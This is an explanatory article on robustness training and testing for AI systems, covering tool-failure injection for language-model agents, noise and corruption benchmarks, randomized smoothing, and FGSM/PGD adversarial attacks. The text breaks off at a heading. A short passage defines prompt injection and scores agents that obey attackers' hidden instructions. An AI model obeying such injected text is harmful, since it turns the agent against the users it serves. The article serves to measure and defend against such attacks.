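# Training AI Systems Under Controlled Perturbation: Which Perturbations Are Used and What They Measure

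## What does it mean to train an AI system under controlled perturbation?

Training under controlled perturbation is a family of machine-learning methods in which developers deliberately disturb an AI system while it learns, so that it works better when similar disturbances occur in use. The disturbance may be noise added to a photograph, a change in the friction of a simulated robot's floor, a hostile message to a chatbot, or a software tool that stops responding. Developers set the kind, strength and frequency of the disturbance. They also use the same disturbances as tests, and much of the research concerns how well success on these tests carries over to real use.

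*Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Amazon, puts a layer of code between a language model agent and the software tools it calls. For example, a customer-service agent handling a refund might call a tool that looks up the order in a shop's database. On some calls the layer doesn't pass the request on, and the agent reads "Error: request timed out after 30s" instead of the order details. A call normally goes through untouched with probability 0.60. Otherwise the layer draws one of nine failures, of which the timeout is the most common. It injects at most five failures per conversation, and at most two in a row on the same tool. The setting is deliberately harsh, with more frequent failures than real tools have. The customer still wants the same refund, so the hope is that the agent learns to try again or get the same data through another tool, instead of giving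 up or inventing an order.

Before this training, the small model Qwen3-4B completed 64.3% of 402 test tasks when its tools worked and 20.1% when they failed. The first figure is its clean accuracy, the success rate with no perturbation. The second is its perturbed accuracy, the success rate on the same tasks with the perturbation applied. The robustness gap is clean accuracy minus perturbed accuracy, here 44.2 points. Training raised perturbed accuracy to 26.4% and left clean accuracy almost unchanged at 64.5%, which narrowed the gap to 38.1 points.

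The gap between a model's scores with and without perturbation can mislead on its own, because a weak model has few points to lose. On a set of telecom support tasks, tool failures lowered the untrained Qwen3-4B's score by only 1.8 points, from 21.1%. They lowered the score of a stronger model, MiniMax-M2.5, by about 20 points, from 91.2% to 71.1%, but it still scored far higher with broken tools than Qwen3-4B did with working ones.

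### The systems that developers perturb

A classifier assigns an input, often an image, to one of a fixed set of labels. Modern classifiers are neural networks, which are long calculations that depend on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that is high when the network's answer is wrong.

Reinforcement learning suits tasks in which no one can supply the right answer for each step. The system acts, its environment responds, and a reward scores the result. Training adjusts the policy, the rule that picks the next action, to make actions that led to high reward more likely. Much robot training uses this method in a simulator.

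Language models are neural networks that produce text piece by piece. A tool-using agent is a language model running in a loop. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) divides this loop into reasoning, acting and observing. The model writes out some reasoning, calls a tool and reads the result, then repeats these steps until it gives a final answer. A bad early result stays in the text the model reads at every later step, so one fault can spoil a long task.

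Developers can put perturbations into this loop through reinforcement learning, as Amazon did, or through examples for the model to imitate. *PALADIN* (2025) uses imitation. It inserts failures into recorded tool-use sessions, cuts each session at the point of failure, and uses GPT-5 to write a recovery, producing more than 50,000 examples.

### The right answer has to stay the same

A perturbation here is a deliberate change to a system's input, environment or internals that should not change the right behavior. The perturbation budget limits how large, frequent or resource-intensive the change may be. The right behavior usually stays the same because of this limit.

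A photograph of a cat with faint random noise added to every pixel still plainly shows a cat. With enough noise, the picture becomes gray static and no viewer could name the animal. A developer who keeps training with the label "cat" is then rewarding the network for guessing, when the right answer would be that the image shows nothing. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) allowed every pixel to change, but none by more than a small fixed amount, to capture what people perceive as similar images. They acknowledged that this was a crude stand-in for similarity and that better ones were needed.

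With agents, it is harder to tell a perturbed task from a new one. *Learning to Act under Noise* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) made simulated users vague, inconsistent or long-winded but left the underlying task alone, so every task stayed solvable. Even so, a user whose wishes change midway comes close to creating a different task. Chen and colleagues at Amazon deliberately create what the strict definition counts as a new task. In some training conversations, their framework blocks every tool that could complete the original task, so the agent should stop and hand over to a human. This distinction matters for scoring because the benchmark gives credit only for completed tasks. They therefore left these conversations out of their final test, and they never rewarded a correct stop. They do not claim that the agent learned when to stop.

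### Average case and worst case

Three short formulas cover most of the methods. Let $x$ be an input, $y$ the right answer, $f_\theta(x)$ the output of a network with weights $\theta$, and $\ell$ the loss. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average. Ordinary training looks for the weights with the lowest average loss on undisturbed data:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\,\ell(f_\theta(x),\,y)\,\big]$$

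Average-case training adds a perturbation $\delta$, drawn at random from a distribution $r$ that the developer has picked, and minimizes the expected loss over those draws:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim r}\big[\,\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y)\,\big]$$

Worst-case training, usually called adversarial training, replaces the random draw with the most damaging perturbation in the set $\Delta$ that the budget allows:

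$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\,\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y)\Big]$$

The answer $y$ is the same in all three, which is the same-answer condition in symbols.

Suppose an image has 100 equally likely perturbations, and the network gets it wrong under exactly one of them. If an error counts as a loss of 1, the ordinary loss on the unperturbed image is 0, the average-case loss is 0.01 and the worst-case loss is 1. Average-case training gains little from fixing that one failure, while worst-case training focuses entirely on it. Which objective is better depends on whether someone will search for the bad perturbation, as an attacker would, or whether it will arise only by chance, as with fog.

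Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, point out that worst-case training tends to lower clean accuracy, and that the maximum inside the formula is hard to compute for deep networks. They propose a compromise that ignores a small, chosen share of perturbations. If that share is 5%, the image above would count as correct.

The same formulas apply to reinforcement learning, where the goal is high reward instead of low loss. Training the Amazon agent with random timeouts is average-case training because it samples failures at random with weighted probabilities instead of searching for the moment when a failure would do the most harm.

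### Three choices in every design

A developer has to settle what to alter, who or what picks the alteration, and how strong it may be.

A perturbation can target the input, the environment or the system's internals, meaning its weights or its activations (the intermediate values a network computes on the way to an answer). Input and environment are easy to confuse in agents. When the Amazon layer simulates wrong data, the tool runs normally and only the result shown to the agent is false. When it simulates a timeout, the tool never runs and the shop's database doesn't change, so retrying a failed cancellation is always safe in this simulator. Real services sometimes fail after carrying out half of a request, which the researchers did not simulate.

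Perturbations can be random, natural or adversarial. In *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025) built random and adversarial perturbers for a simulated power grid, where an AI agent recommends ways to relieve overloaded lines. All of them alter the agent's readings but not the grid itself. A random perturber sets a measurement to zero or rescales it, as a faulty sensor might, for half an hour on average. Another estimates at every step which small changes to the readings would do most to make the agent's best action look unattractive. A third uses reinforcement learning to learn when and how to alter the readings. The researchers used the perturbers to test a finished agent, but the same code could be used in training. For image classification, *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) has one measure for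 random noise and another for adversarial perturbations, based on the smallest change that flips a label.

Researchers can choose perturbations by copying disturbances that have already happened. In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tied each of their 22 perturbations to a bug report or a published study. In one bug report, an OpenAI software development kit froze when two servers offered tools with the same name.

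The strength of the perturbation is the easiest choice to get wrong. Wu and colleagues made tools fail at random while training a travel-planning agent, then tested it with tools that worked. Test results barely changed at failure rates up to 5% per call, but they dropped clearly at 10%, and training became slower and less steady. Small failure rates compound over a task. With nine calls, about 61% of attempts meet at least one failure at the 10% rate, compared with 37% at 5%. The researchers attribute the worse results at 10% to the agent completing too few tasks to get a useful reward signal.

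The Amazon agent trained with failures on up to 40% of calls and lost no clean accuracy. The tasks and models differ, so the results are not directly comparable, but half of that agent's attempts at each task ran without failures, and early training allowed only two failures per conversation. The strength of a perturbation depends on more than the failure rate per call. Chen, Cai and colleagues tie the noise level to the agent's progress, adding noise only once the robustness gap has fallen below five points.

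### What each kind of perturbation measures

| Perturbation | What it imitates | What a test with it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise or blur in an input | Poor sensors, bad weather, damaged files | Average accuracy on degraded inputs |
| Small input changes chosen to cause errors | An attacker who can probe the model | Accuracy in the worst case within the budget |
| Randomized simulator settings (domain randomization) | A real environment unlike the simulator | Transfer to new conditions |
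| Hostile text | Users or web pages that try to manipulate a model | Resistance to manipulation |
| Vague or inconsistent requests | Ordinary users | Whether an agent finds the goal and keeps to it |
| Loud tool failures, such as timeouts | Outages and software updates | Recovery by retrying or switching tools |
| Quiet tool failures, such as plausible wrong data | Stale or corrupted records | Detection of errors |
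| Noise in weights or activations | Hardware faults, rounding, later changes to a model | Stability of the network itself |

The last column matters most, because similar-looking tests can measure different abilities. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) separates faults that an agent can read from faults that it must infer. A timeout comes with an error message, while a number that is wrong by 20 to 60 percent looks like any other number. An agent that retries after every error message will do well on timeouts, but they won't teach it to detect a price that is a week out of date. In *AgentCheck*, Mazumder and Lia (2026) ran five agents through 120 fault scenarios and found that the agents usually failed by confidently using wrong tool output, without crashing.

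A single robustness score hides the differences between types of perturbation. Across the 21 models that Zhou and colleagues tested, typos and rewordings lowered accuracy by less than five points, runtime errors such as timeouts lowered it by about 30, and misleading tool names and descriptions lowered it by about 40.

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email, to redirect the agent. The attack success rate is the share of attacked tasks on which the attacker gets the intended result. It has to be measured separately from perturbed accuracy because an agent can fail at its task without doing what the attacker wanted. For example, if an agent completes 70 of 100 attacked tasks properly, obeys the attacker in 10, and achieves nothing in 20, its perturbed accuracy is 70% and the attack success rate is 10%. Both figures depend on how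 hard the attacker tried, and an attack adapted to the defense may succeed much more often.

### Robustness, resilience and antifragility

Robustness is how little performance falls when a perturbation is applied. Resilience, in the strict sense, is how far and how fast performance recovers afterwards. For example, suppose two agents each complete 90% of their tasks per day until a supplier changes its database on day 3. Agent A drops to 80% and stays there through day 10. Agent B drops to 40%, climbs to 60% the next day and is back at 90% on day 5. A is more robust and B is more resilient, but both lose a total of 80 percentage-point days through day 10, so the total loss doesn't show the difference. Tjhay and colleagues therefore record the depth of the fall and the time to recover as well as the area between the curves.

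Researchers often write "resilience" when they have measured robustness. An agent that retries after a timeout has recovered in the everyday sense, but if the test records only whether it finished the task, the recovery shows up as a smaller robustness gap.

In their AI safety paper *Position*, Jin and Lee (2025) go beyond both, proposing that each new stressor should widen the range of conditions a system can handle. They call such systems "antifragile", Nassim Taleb's word for things that get better under stress. They consider one-time tests before release insufficient because environments change and developers' pictures of the world are incomplete. They prove that for any setting with at least three states and two steps, there is a distorted picture of the world that makes a disastrous plan look best. They conclude that such disasters are inevitable in complex systems, but the theorem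 shows only that these distortions are possible, not that a particular developer has one.

Jin and Lee argue that stress tests should be run in simulations or small trials where failures are recoverable, with the ordinary safeguards still in place. This is their answer to the objection that safety calls for caution rather than experiments. They concede that existing practice, such as benchmarks that gather new adversarial examples in rounds, covers only part of what they propose. Perturbation training as developers mostly practice it covers less. An agent whose weights stay fixed after release may handle a timeout well, but it won't get better at handling timeouts unless someone collects the failures and retrains it.

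## What does training with random noise and corrupted data achieve?

Adding random noise to a model's inputs during training makes its output less sensitive to small changes in those inputs. For a linear model, a few lines of algebra give the exact size of the effect. No such formula exists for photographs with fog, blur or compression damage, so researchers train on altered images and measure the effect.

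### Noise acts as a penalty on sensitivity

A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Let $w$ be the list of weights, $x$ the inputs and $y$ the right answer, so that the prediction is $w\cdot x$. During training, the developer adds an independent random number to each input, drawn from a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and variance $s^2$. If $\varepsilon$ is the list of these numbers, the squared error is:

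$$(w\cdot(x+\varepsilon)-y)^2=(w\cdot x-y)^2+2(w\cdot x-y)(w\cdot\varepsilon)+(w\cdot\varepsilon)^2$$

Now take the average over the noise. The middle term disappears because $\varepsilon$ averages to zero. In the last term, the products of different noise values also average to zero, and each squared noise value averages to $s^2$. This leaves:

$$\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\big[(w\cdot(x+\varepsilon)-y)^2\big]=(w\cdot x-y)^2+s^2\lVert w\rVert^2$$

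Here $\lVert w\rVert^2$ is the squared length of the weight vector. With weights (3, 4) it is 9 + 16 = 25, so noise with $s=0.1$ adds 0.01 × 25 = 0.25 to the expected error. Statisticians add the same penalty on purpose in ridge regression, and *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (2013) points out that the match is exact for linear regression.

The penalty changes which weights training finds. Suppose the right answer is always twice a single input, the inputs have an average square of 1, and $s=0.5$. Ordinary training finds a weight of 2, which has no error on clean inputs and an average error of 1.0 on noisy ones. Training with noise finds a weight of 1.6, which raises the error on clean inputs to 0.16 but lowers the error on noisy ones to 0.80. When there are few training examples, noise can also improve results on clean inputs, because it makes it harder for the model to fit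 the quirks of individual examples.

Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, worked out what happens in a nonlinear network. He assumed small noise and expanded the network's output around each training input. The penalty then falls on the slopes of the output with respect to the inputs:

$$s^2\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_i\Big(\frac{\partial f_\theta(x)}{\partial x_i}\Big)^2\Big]$$

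(Bishop puts a factor of ½ in front of the error, so his penalty is half this size.) In a linear model the slopes are the weights, so the two formulas agree. In a network the slopes vary with the input, so the weights can stay large as long as the output is fairly flat around the training data. The expansion also produces a term for the curvature of the output. Bishop showed that if the network is flexible enough to fit the average target for each input, this term vanishes, to the same order of approximation, at the weights that minimize the total error. These results depend on the noise being weak and don't hold when it is strong.

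### How ImageNet-C scores corrupted images

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built the standard test for damaged photographs. It applies 15 corruptions to the validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The corruptions come in four families:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
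- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

The ImageNet-C benchmark applies 15 corruptions at five severities each, which makes 75 versions of the test set. It is for testing only. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on these corruptions because a network can learn one kind of blur and still fail on another. They supply four other corruptions for tuning.

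Let $E^f_{s,c}$ be the share of images that network $f$ gets wrong under corruption $c$ at severity $s$. The corruption error compares this with the errors of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and the mean corruption error (mCE) averages over the 15 corruptions:

$$\mathrm{CE}^f_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}},\qquad \mathrm{mCE}^f=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c}\mathrm{CE}^f_c$$

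Dividing by AlexNet's error rate keeps the hardest corruptions from dominating the average. Fog, for example, often hides the object, while a change in brightness rarely does. If AlexNet gets 80% of foggy images and 40% of brightened ones wrong, and a newer network gets 60% and 30% wrong, the newer network scores 75% on both. Any reference network would work, but the choice affects how much each corruption counts. In this example, an improvement of one percentage point on brightness changes the score twice as much as the same improvement on fog.

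An mCE of 75% therefore means that a network's error rates on corrupted images average three quarters of AlexNet's, not that it gets three quarters of the images wrong. The mCE can also fall just because a network is more accurate on all images, including clean ones. ResNet-50, a widely used image network, had an mCE of 76.7%, compared with AlexNet's 100%, but its error rate on clean images was also much lower, at 23.9% against 43.5%. So Hendrycks and Dietterich also computed a relative mCE, which subtracts each network's clean error before dividing. ResNet-50 scored 105.0% on this measure, meaning that corruption raised its error rate slightly more than it raised AlexNet's.

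*Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) points out that the score also depends on which corruptions are in the set. It defines two corruptions as overlapping when networks' robustness to one is correlated with their robustness to the other. Including overlapping corruptions means measuring much the same ability more than once.

### How AugMix works

Data augmentation means training on altered copies of the examples. The obvious recipe is to apply several random alterations in a row, but the picture soon stops looking like a photograph of anything. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, kept the variety and limited the damage by blending altered copies together. For each training image, the method works as follows:

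1. Build three chains of one to three random operations each, such as a small rotation, a shift or a reduction in the number of color levels.
2. Apply each chain to the original image, which gives three altered copies.
3. Draw three random weights that sum to 1 and average the copies, pixel by pixel, with those weights.
4. Draw a random number between 0 and 1 and use it to blend this average with the original image.
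5. Repeat the whole process to get a second mixed image.
6. Run the original and both mixed images through the network, and train it to label the original correctly and to give similar predictions for all three.

The loss for the last step is:

$$\ell(p_{\text{orig}},y)+\lambda\,\mathrm{JS}(p_{\text{orig}};\,p_{1};\,p_{2})$$

Each $p$ is the network's list of class probabilities for one of the three images, and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to agreement. JS, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, is the mean distance of the three lists from their average, so it is zero when all three predictions agree.

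Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues left out of AugMix any operations that resemble ImageNet-C's corruptions, including contrast and brightness changes and every kind of noise and blur, so the test corruptions were held out from training. AugMix lowered ResNet-50's mean corruption error (mCE) from 80.6% to 68.4% and its clean error from 23.9% to 22.4%, so the gain in robustness did not reduce clean accuracy here.

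Most of the improvement came from varying the alterations. On a corrupted version of CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, a standard network had an error rate of 26.9%. Applying one random chain of alterations to each image lowered this to 17.0%, mixing several chains lowered it to 13.1%, and adding the agreement term lowered it to 11.2%. Adding another blending method then raised the error to 13.3%. Alterations can also change the correct answer, since swapping the colors of a bird can turn it into a picture of another species.

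The baseline ResNet-50 in this experiment had the same clean error as the one that Hendrycks and Dietterich tested, but its mCE was about four points higher. If a method beats a number copied from another paper by two or three points, a difference in set-up may therefore explain the lead.

### Corruption robustness in 2025 and 2026

Networks without special training still do badly on noisy images. In *A Validation Strategy for Deep Learning Models*, Nuhu, Kebria and colleagues (2025) give the example of a small convolutional network with about 6% error on clean CIFAR-10 images and about 65% under Gaussian noise. They propose finding the training images whose labels flip most easily under small random changes, testing the network on corrupted versions of those images, and retraining it on the corruptions that hurt performance most. This is a sensible way to repair known weaknesses, but the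 candidate corruptions come from the standard benchmarks, so a better score on a selected one is weak evidence of how the network would handle new corruptions.

*Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) examines when robustness develops by comparing a network's internal features for clean images and corrupted copies throughout ordinary training. In the shallow layers, which process the image first and respond to simple patterns such as textures, the two sets of features were most alike early in training and then drifted apart. The drift was larger for more severe corruptions and did not appear in the deeper layers. AugMix does not correct this drift, since its gains are almost entirely in the deeper layers.

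One remedy freezes the shallow layers early in training while the rest of the network keeps learning. Another resets those layers to an earlier state partway through training, then trains them very slowly. ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 42.5% with freezing and to 43.1% with the reset, without any corrupted images in training.

The evidence that the remedies work is stronger than the evidence for why they work. The early peak is in the similarity of features, which doesn't show that the whole network is more accurate on corrupted images early in training. When Yang and colleagues varied the freezing point on a smaller network from epoch 0 to epoch 40 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), every choice beat ordinary training, and the earlier ones did slightly better. Freezing at epoch 0 leaves the shallow layers at their random starting weights, so at least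 some of the gain may come from stopping these layers from learning fragile patterns later, rather than from preserving something robust that they learned early.

The gains also vary with the test. Adding the reset to AugMix lowered mCE on ImageNet-C from 71.7% to 68.9%, but it also lowered clean accuracy from 76.1% to 74.1%, and the combination did slightly worse than AugMix alone on a second set of corruptions. On a task that requires labeling every pixel of a street scene, one network's score rose from 36.2 to 39.9 on simulated corruptions but only from 42.4 to 42.5 on photographs taken in real fog, rain, snow and darkness.

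The optimizer, the rule that turns errors into changes to the weights, also affects robustness. Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, trained networks on clean images with three optimizers, tuning each separately but keeping the data and training length the same. Muon, the newest of the three, gave the highest average accuracy on ImageNet-C for both networks they tested, though on ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, plain stochastic gradient descent did slightly better on blur and digital corruptions. If a comparison of augmentation methods also changes the optimizer, readers can't tell which of the two made the difference.

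### Randomized smoothing

All of these results are averages over particular corruptions, so an attacker could still find a small change that defeats the network. Randomized smoothing uses random noise in a way that can guarantee protection against such changes, up to a certain size. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the tightest version of this guarantee for Gaussian noise.

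A "smoothed" classifier combines an ordinary classification network with a voting procedure. It makes many copies of an image $x$, adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each, classifies them all with the network, and returns the most common answer. This works only if the network can recognize noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained it on images with the same amount of noise.

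Suppose the network classifies a share $p$ of the noisy copies as "cat", with $p$ above one half. An attacker adds a change $\delta$ to the image, which shifts the cloud of noisy copies by a distance $\lVert\delta\rVert$. If this distance is small compared with $\sigma$, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the share of votes for "cat" can't change much.

To find how far it can change, imagine the network that is worst for the defender. It still answers "cat" on a share $p$ of the original cloud, but loses as many votes as possible when the cloud moves. Cohen and colleagues show that this network has a flat boundary at right angles to the direction of the attack, with "cat" on the near side. Let $\Phi(z)$ be the share of a bell curve that lies below $z$ standard deviations, and $\Phi^{-1}$ its inverse. For a share $p$ of the original cloud to lie on the near side, the boundary must be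 at a distance $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from $x$. The attack uses up $\lVert\delta\rVert$ of that distance, so the share of votes for "cat" is still at least:

$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{\sigma}\Big)$$

"Cat" keeps its majority as long as this is above one half, which means as long as the expression in the brackets is above zero. The certified radius is therefore:

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

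With noise of 0.5 and a top-class probability of 0.9, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is about 1.28, so $R$ is about 0.64. A change of length 0.32 could cut the share of votes for "cat" from 90% to as little as 74%, and a change just short of 0.64 could cut it to barely above 50%. No method can prove a larger radius from these vote shares alone, because a network with the same shares could fail just beyond it.

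### What the guarantee covers

Within the radius, the smoothed classifier's answer is the same for every possible change to the image, whoever or whatever makes it. An attacker who knows the whole system gains nothing from that knowledge. This is much stronger than surviving a list of attacks, but it has limits:

- **The answer may be wrong.** The guarantee is that the answer stays the same, so a picture of a dog can be certified as "cat". Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and certifies at a given radius.
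- **It applies to the vote.** The original network has no guarantee when it classifies a single image.
- **It depends on sampling.** Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a large network. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the top class and 100,000 more to find a cautious lower bound on $p$. The chance of certifying a false radius was at most 0.1% per image, and the procedure abstained if it could not establish a majority. In everyday use, with fewer copies, an attacker inside the radius can still make the vote close enough to force an abstention.
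- **The radius is small.** It measures the square root of the sum of squared changes to the color values, on a scale from 0 to 1. A radius of 0.64 allows a change of about 16 steps out of 255 in each of 100 values. But an image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 color values, and brightening all of them by a single step, which no viewer would notice, is already a change of about 1.52. The classifier would probably survive this, but the certificate does not cover it, and it covers fog or rotation even less.

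More noise allows a larger certified radius but hides more of the image. Among the 2019 classifiers, the one with the best certified accuracy at radius 0.5 had a clean accuracy of 67%, while the one with the best certified accuracy at radius 3.0 had a clean accuracy of 44%.

Certified accuracy on ImageNet has risen a good deal since then. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, passed images through a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise, before classifying them. The denoised images still differ slightly from real photographs, so the researchers searched for the noise that led to the denoised images hardest to classify and trained the classifier on those images.

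| Radius | Certified accuracy, Cohen and colleagues | Certified accuracy, Hedayatnia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 74% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 64% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 40% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 29% |

The improvement over 2019 is clear, although some of it comes from using much larger networks. The lead over the best earlier method of the same type is less certain. At radius 1.0 the lead is five points (64% against 59%), but the test used only 100 images, so sampling error alone is around nine points either way.

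Certification is also slow. *RRISE* (2026) reports that certifying ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, with 100,000 noisy copies of each, takes over 1,500 hours on a graphics processor. It explores predicting the radius with fewer runs of the network. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) is nearly ten times faster because it replaces the sampling with a calculation that treats the network as linear near each image. Its certificates are only as reliable as that approximation, whereas the proof by Cohen and colleagues assumes nothing about the network.

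## How does training against worst-case inputs work, and what has it achieved?

Adversarial training changes each input in the most damaging way the perturbation budget allows, whereas the previous section's methods add random noise. Worst-case changes and random noise of the same size can have very different effects. Researchers have studied this difference most closely in image classifiers.

### Why a noise test says little about an attacker

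For example, a linear model might have 1,000 inputs, each with a weight of 0.1 or −0.1, and output "cat" when the weighted sum of its inputs, the score, is above zero. If an attacker can change each input by at most 0.01, the best attack lowers every input with a positive weight by 0.01 and raises every input with a negative weight by 0.01. Each change lowers the score by 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, so all 1,000 changes together lower it by 1.0.

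If each input changes by 0.01 in a random direction, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically moves by 0.001 × √1000, or about 0.03. A picture with a score of 0.5 is practically safe from this noise, because flipping the answer would take a change of about 16 standard deviations, but the attacker can flip it with little more than half the budget.

The gap widens with the number of inputs. If all $n$ weights have the same size, the worst case is $\sqrt{n}$ times the typical random effect, or about 388 times for an ImageNet picture with 150,528 color values. Training with noise does little to close the gap. The penalty from the previous section, $s^2\lVert w\rVert^2$, is only 0.0001 × 10 = 0.001 in this example, so it has very little effect on the weights.

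Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made this argument and tested it on handwritten digits. The attack could change each pixel by up to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. A network without special training got 89.4% of attacked digits wrong. Networks trained with random noise of up to the same size got 86.2% or 90.4% wrong, depending on the type of noise. A network trained on attacked digits got 17.9% wrong.

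The example shows that a model can be vulnerable simply because it has many inputs, but it doesn't fully explain deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that real networks behave less linearly in the direction of an attack than in random directions, which contradicts the assumption behind the linear explanation.

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) offer a geometric explanation for adversarial examples. They estimated that the images an ordinary CIFAR-10 network confidently calls "cat" spread across about 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions, while real photographs of one class spread across about 10. If the "cat" region extends across nearly every dimension, almost any image is close to one the network calls "cat". Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had smaller regions,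 but even the best still spread across about 250 dimensions. This is a correlation, so it doesn't establish that shrinking the regions would make a network robust.

### FGSM: an attack in one step

No formula gives the worst perturbation for a deep network, so developers approximate it using the gradient, which measures how a slight change in each pixel would change the loss.

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which works as follows:

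1. Run the image through the network and compute the loss for the correct label.
2. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to every pixel value.
3. Raise each value by the full budget $\epsilon$ where the gradient is positive, and lower it by $\epsilon$ where the gradient is negative.
4. Train the network to give the original label for the altered image.

In symbols, the altered image is:

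$$x_{\text{adv}}=x+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big)$$

This is exactly the worst case for the linear model above, but for a deep network it is an estimate based on the slope of the loss at the starting point. Training must recompute the attack for every batch of images because each update to the weights changes what fools the network. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to clean and attacked images in the loss.

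### PGD: an attack in many steps

Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several smaller steps and checks the slope again at each one:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Move every pixel value by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Pull back any value that has moved more than $\epsilon$ from the original, and keep all values within the valid range for an image.
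4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times, then train on the result.

The update in steps 2 and 3 is:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\Big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\ell(f_\theta(x^t),y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $\Pi$ pulls the input back within the allowed range. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues took seven steps of 2/255 with a budget of 8/255, so a pixel value of 100 on the usual scale from 0 to 255 could end anywhere from 92 to 108. Each step needs another forward and backward pass through the network, so training takes several times more computation.

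Danskin's theorem justifies training on the attacked image as if it were ordinary data. If the attack finds the true maximum of the loss and the loss is smooth, the gradient at that image is the right gradient for the worst-case objective. Neither condition holds exactly for these networks, but the worst-case loss still fell steadily during training.

PGD can miss the worst perturbation. To look for signs of this, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images. The runs ended at many different perturbations but with very similar losses, so the researchers conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. This is good evidence about gradient-based search, but it can't rule out rare, much worse perturbations that such a search doesn't reach.

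*Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues, 2026) explains why the worst-case input can't be found exactly in practice. One alternative replaces the hard limit on how far an image can be changed with a penalty for changing it. If the penalty is high enough, the search has a single peak and becomes easy, but the attack then barely changes the image, and the method is in effect ordinary training.

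Measured robust accuracy, meaning accuracy under attack, is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network scored 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. Testers also restart the attack. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) ran 20-step PGD with three restarts and kept the worst result for each image.

### Two ways for the training to go wrong

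Single-step training can fail suddenly. FGSM moves every pixel by the full budget (unless the gradient is zero), so the network trains only on the corners of the allowed region. It can learn to classify those corners correctly while still misclassifying points between them. In this failure, called catastrophic overfitting, accuracy against FGSM stays high or rises while accuracy against PGD collapses to nearly zero, sometimes within one pass through the data. Mądry and colleagues saw a version of this at large budgets, where their FGSM-trained networks had no resistance to PGD and also did badly on clean images. At small budgets the loss is often close enough to linear for FGSM to work well.

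Developers can catch the collapse by running a short PGD test during training. Random starting points also help. In 2020, Wong, Rice and Kolter published a fast method that combines single steps with random starts. Their network reached 43.21% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, close to what Mądry and colleagues got with seven steps.

Robust overfitting develops more slowly and also affects PGD training. Accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising, but accuracy on attacked test images peaks and then declines. This decline may not show up in accuracy on clean images. Goodfellow and colleagues had already noticed in 2014 that error on clean validation images leveled off while error on attacked ones kept changing, so they used the attacked images to decide when to stop training.

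Some newer methods have nearly removed the decline. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) reports that a small network trained on CIFAR-10 with one of these methods, ReBAT, scored 50.72% at its best point in training and 50.70% at the end. When the gap between the two scores is larger, readers need to know which one a paper reports and whether the researchers used the test images to pick the best point.

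### TRADES puts a price on robustness

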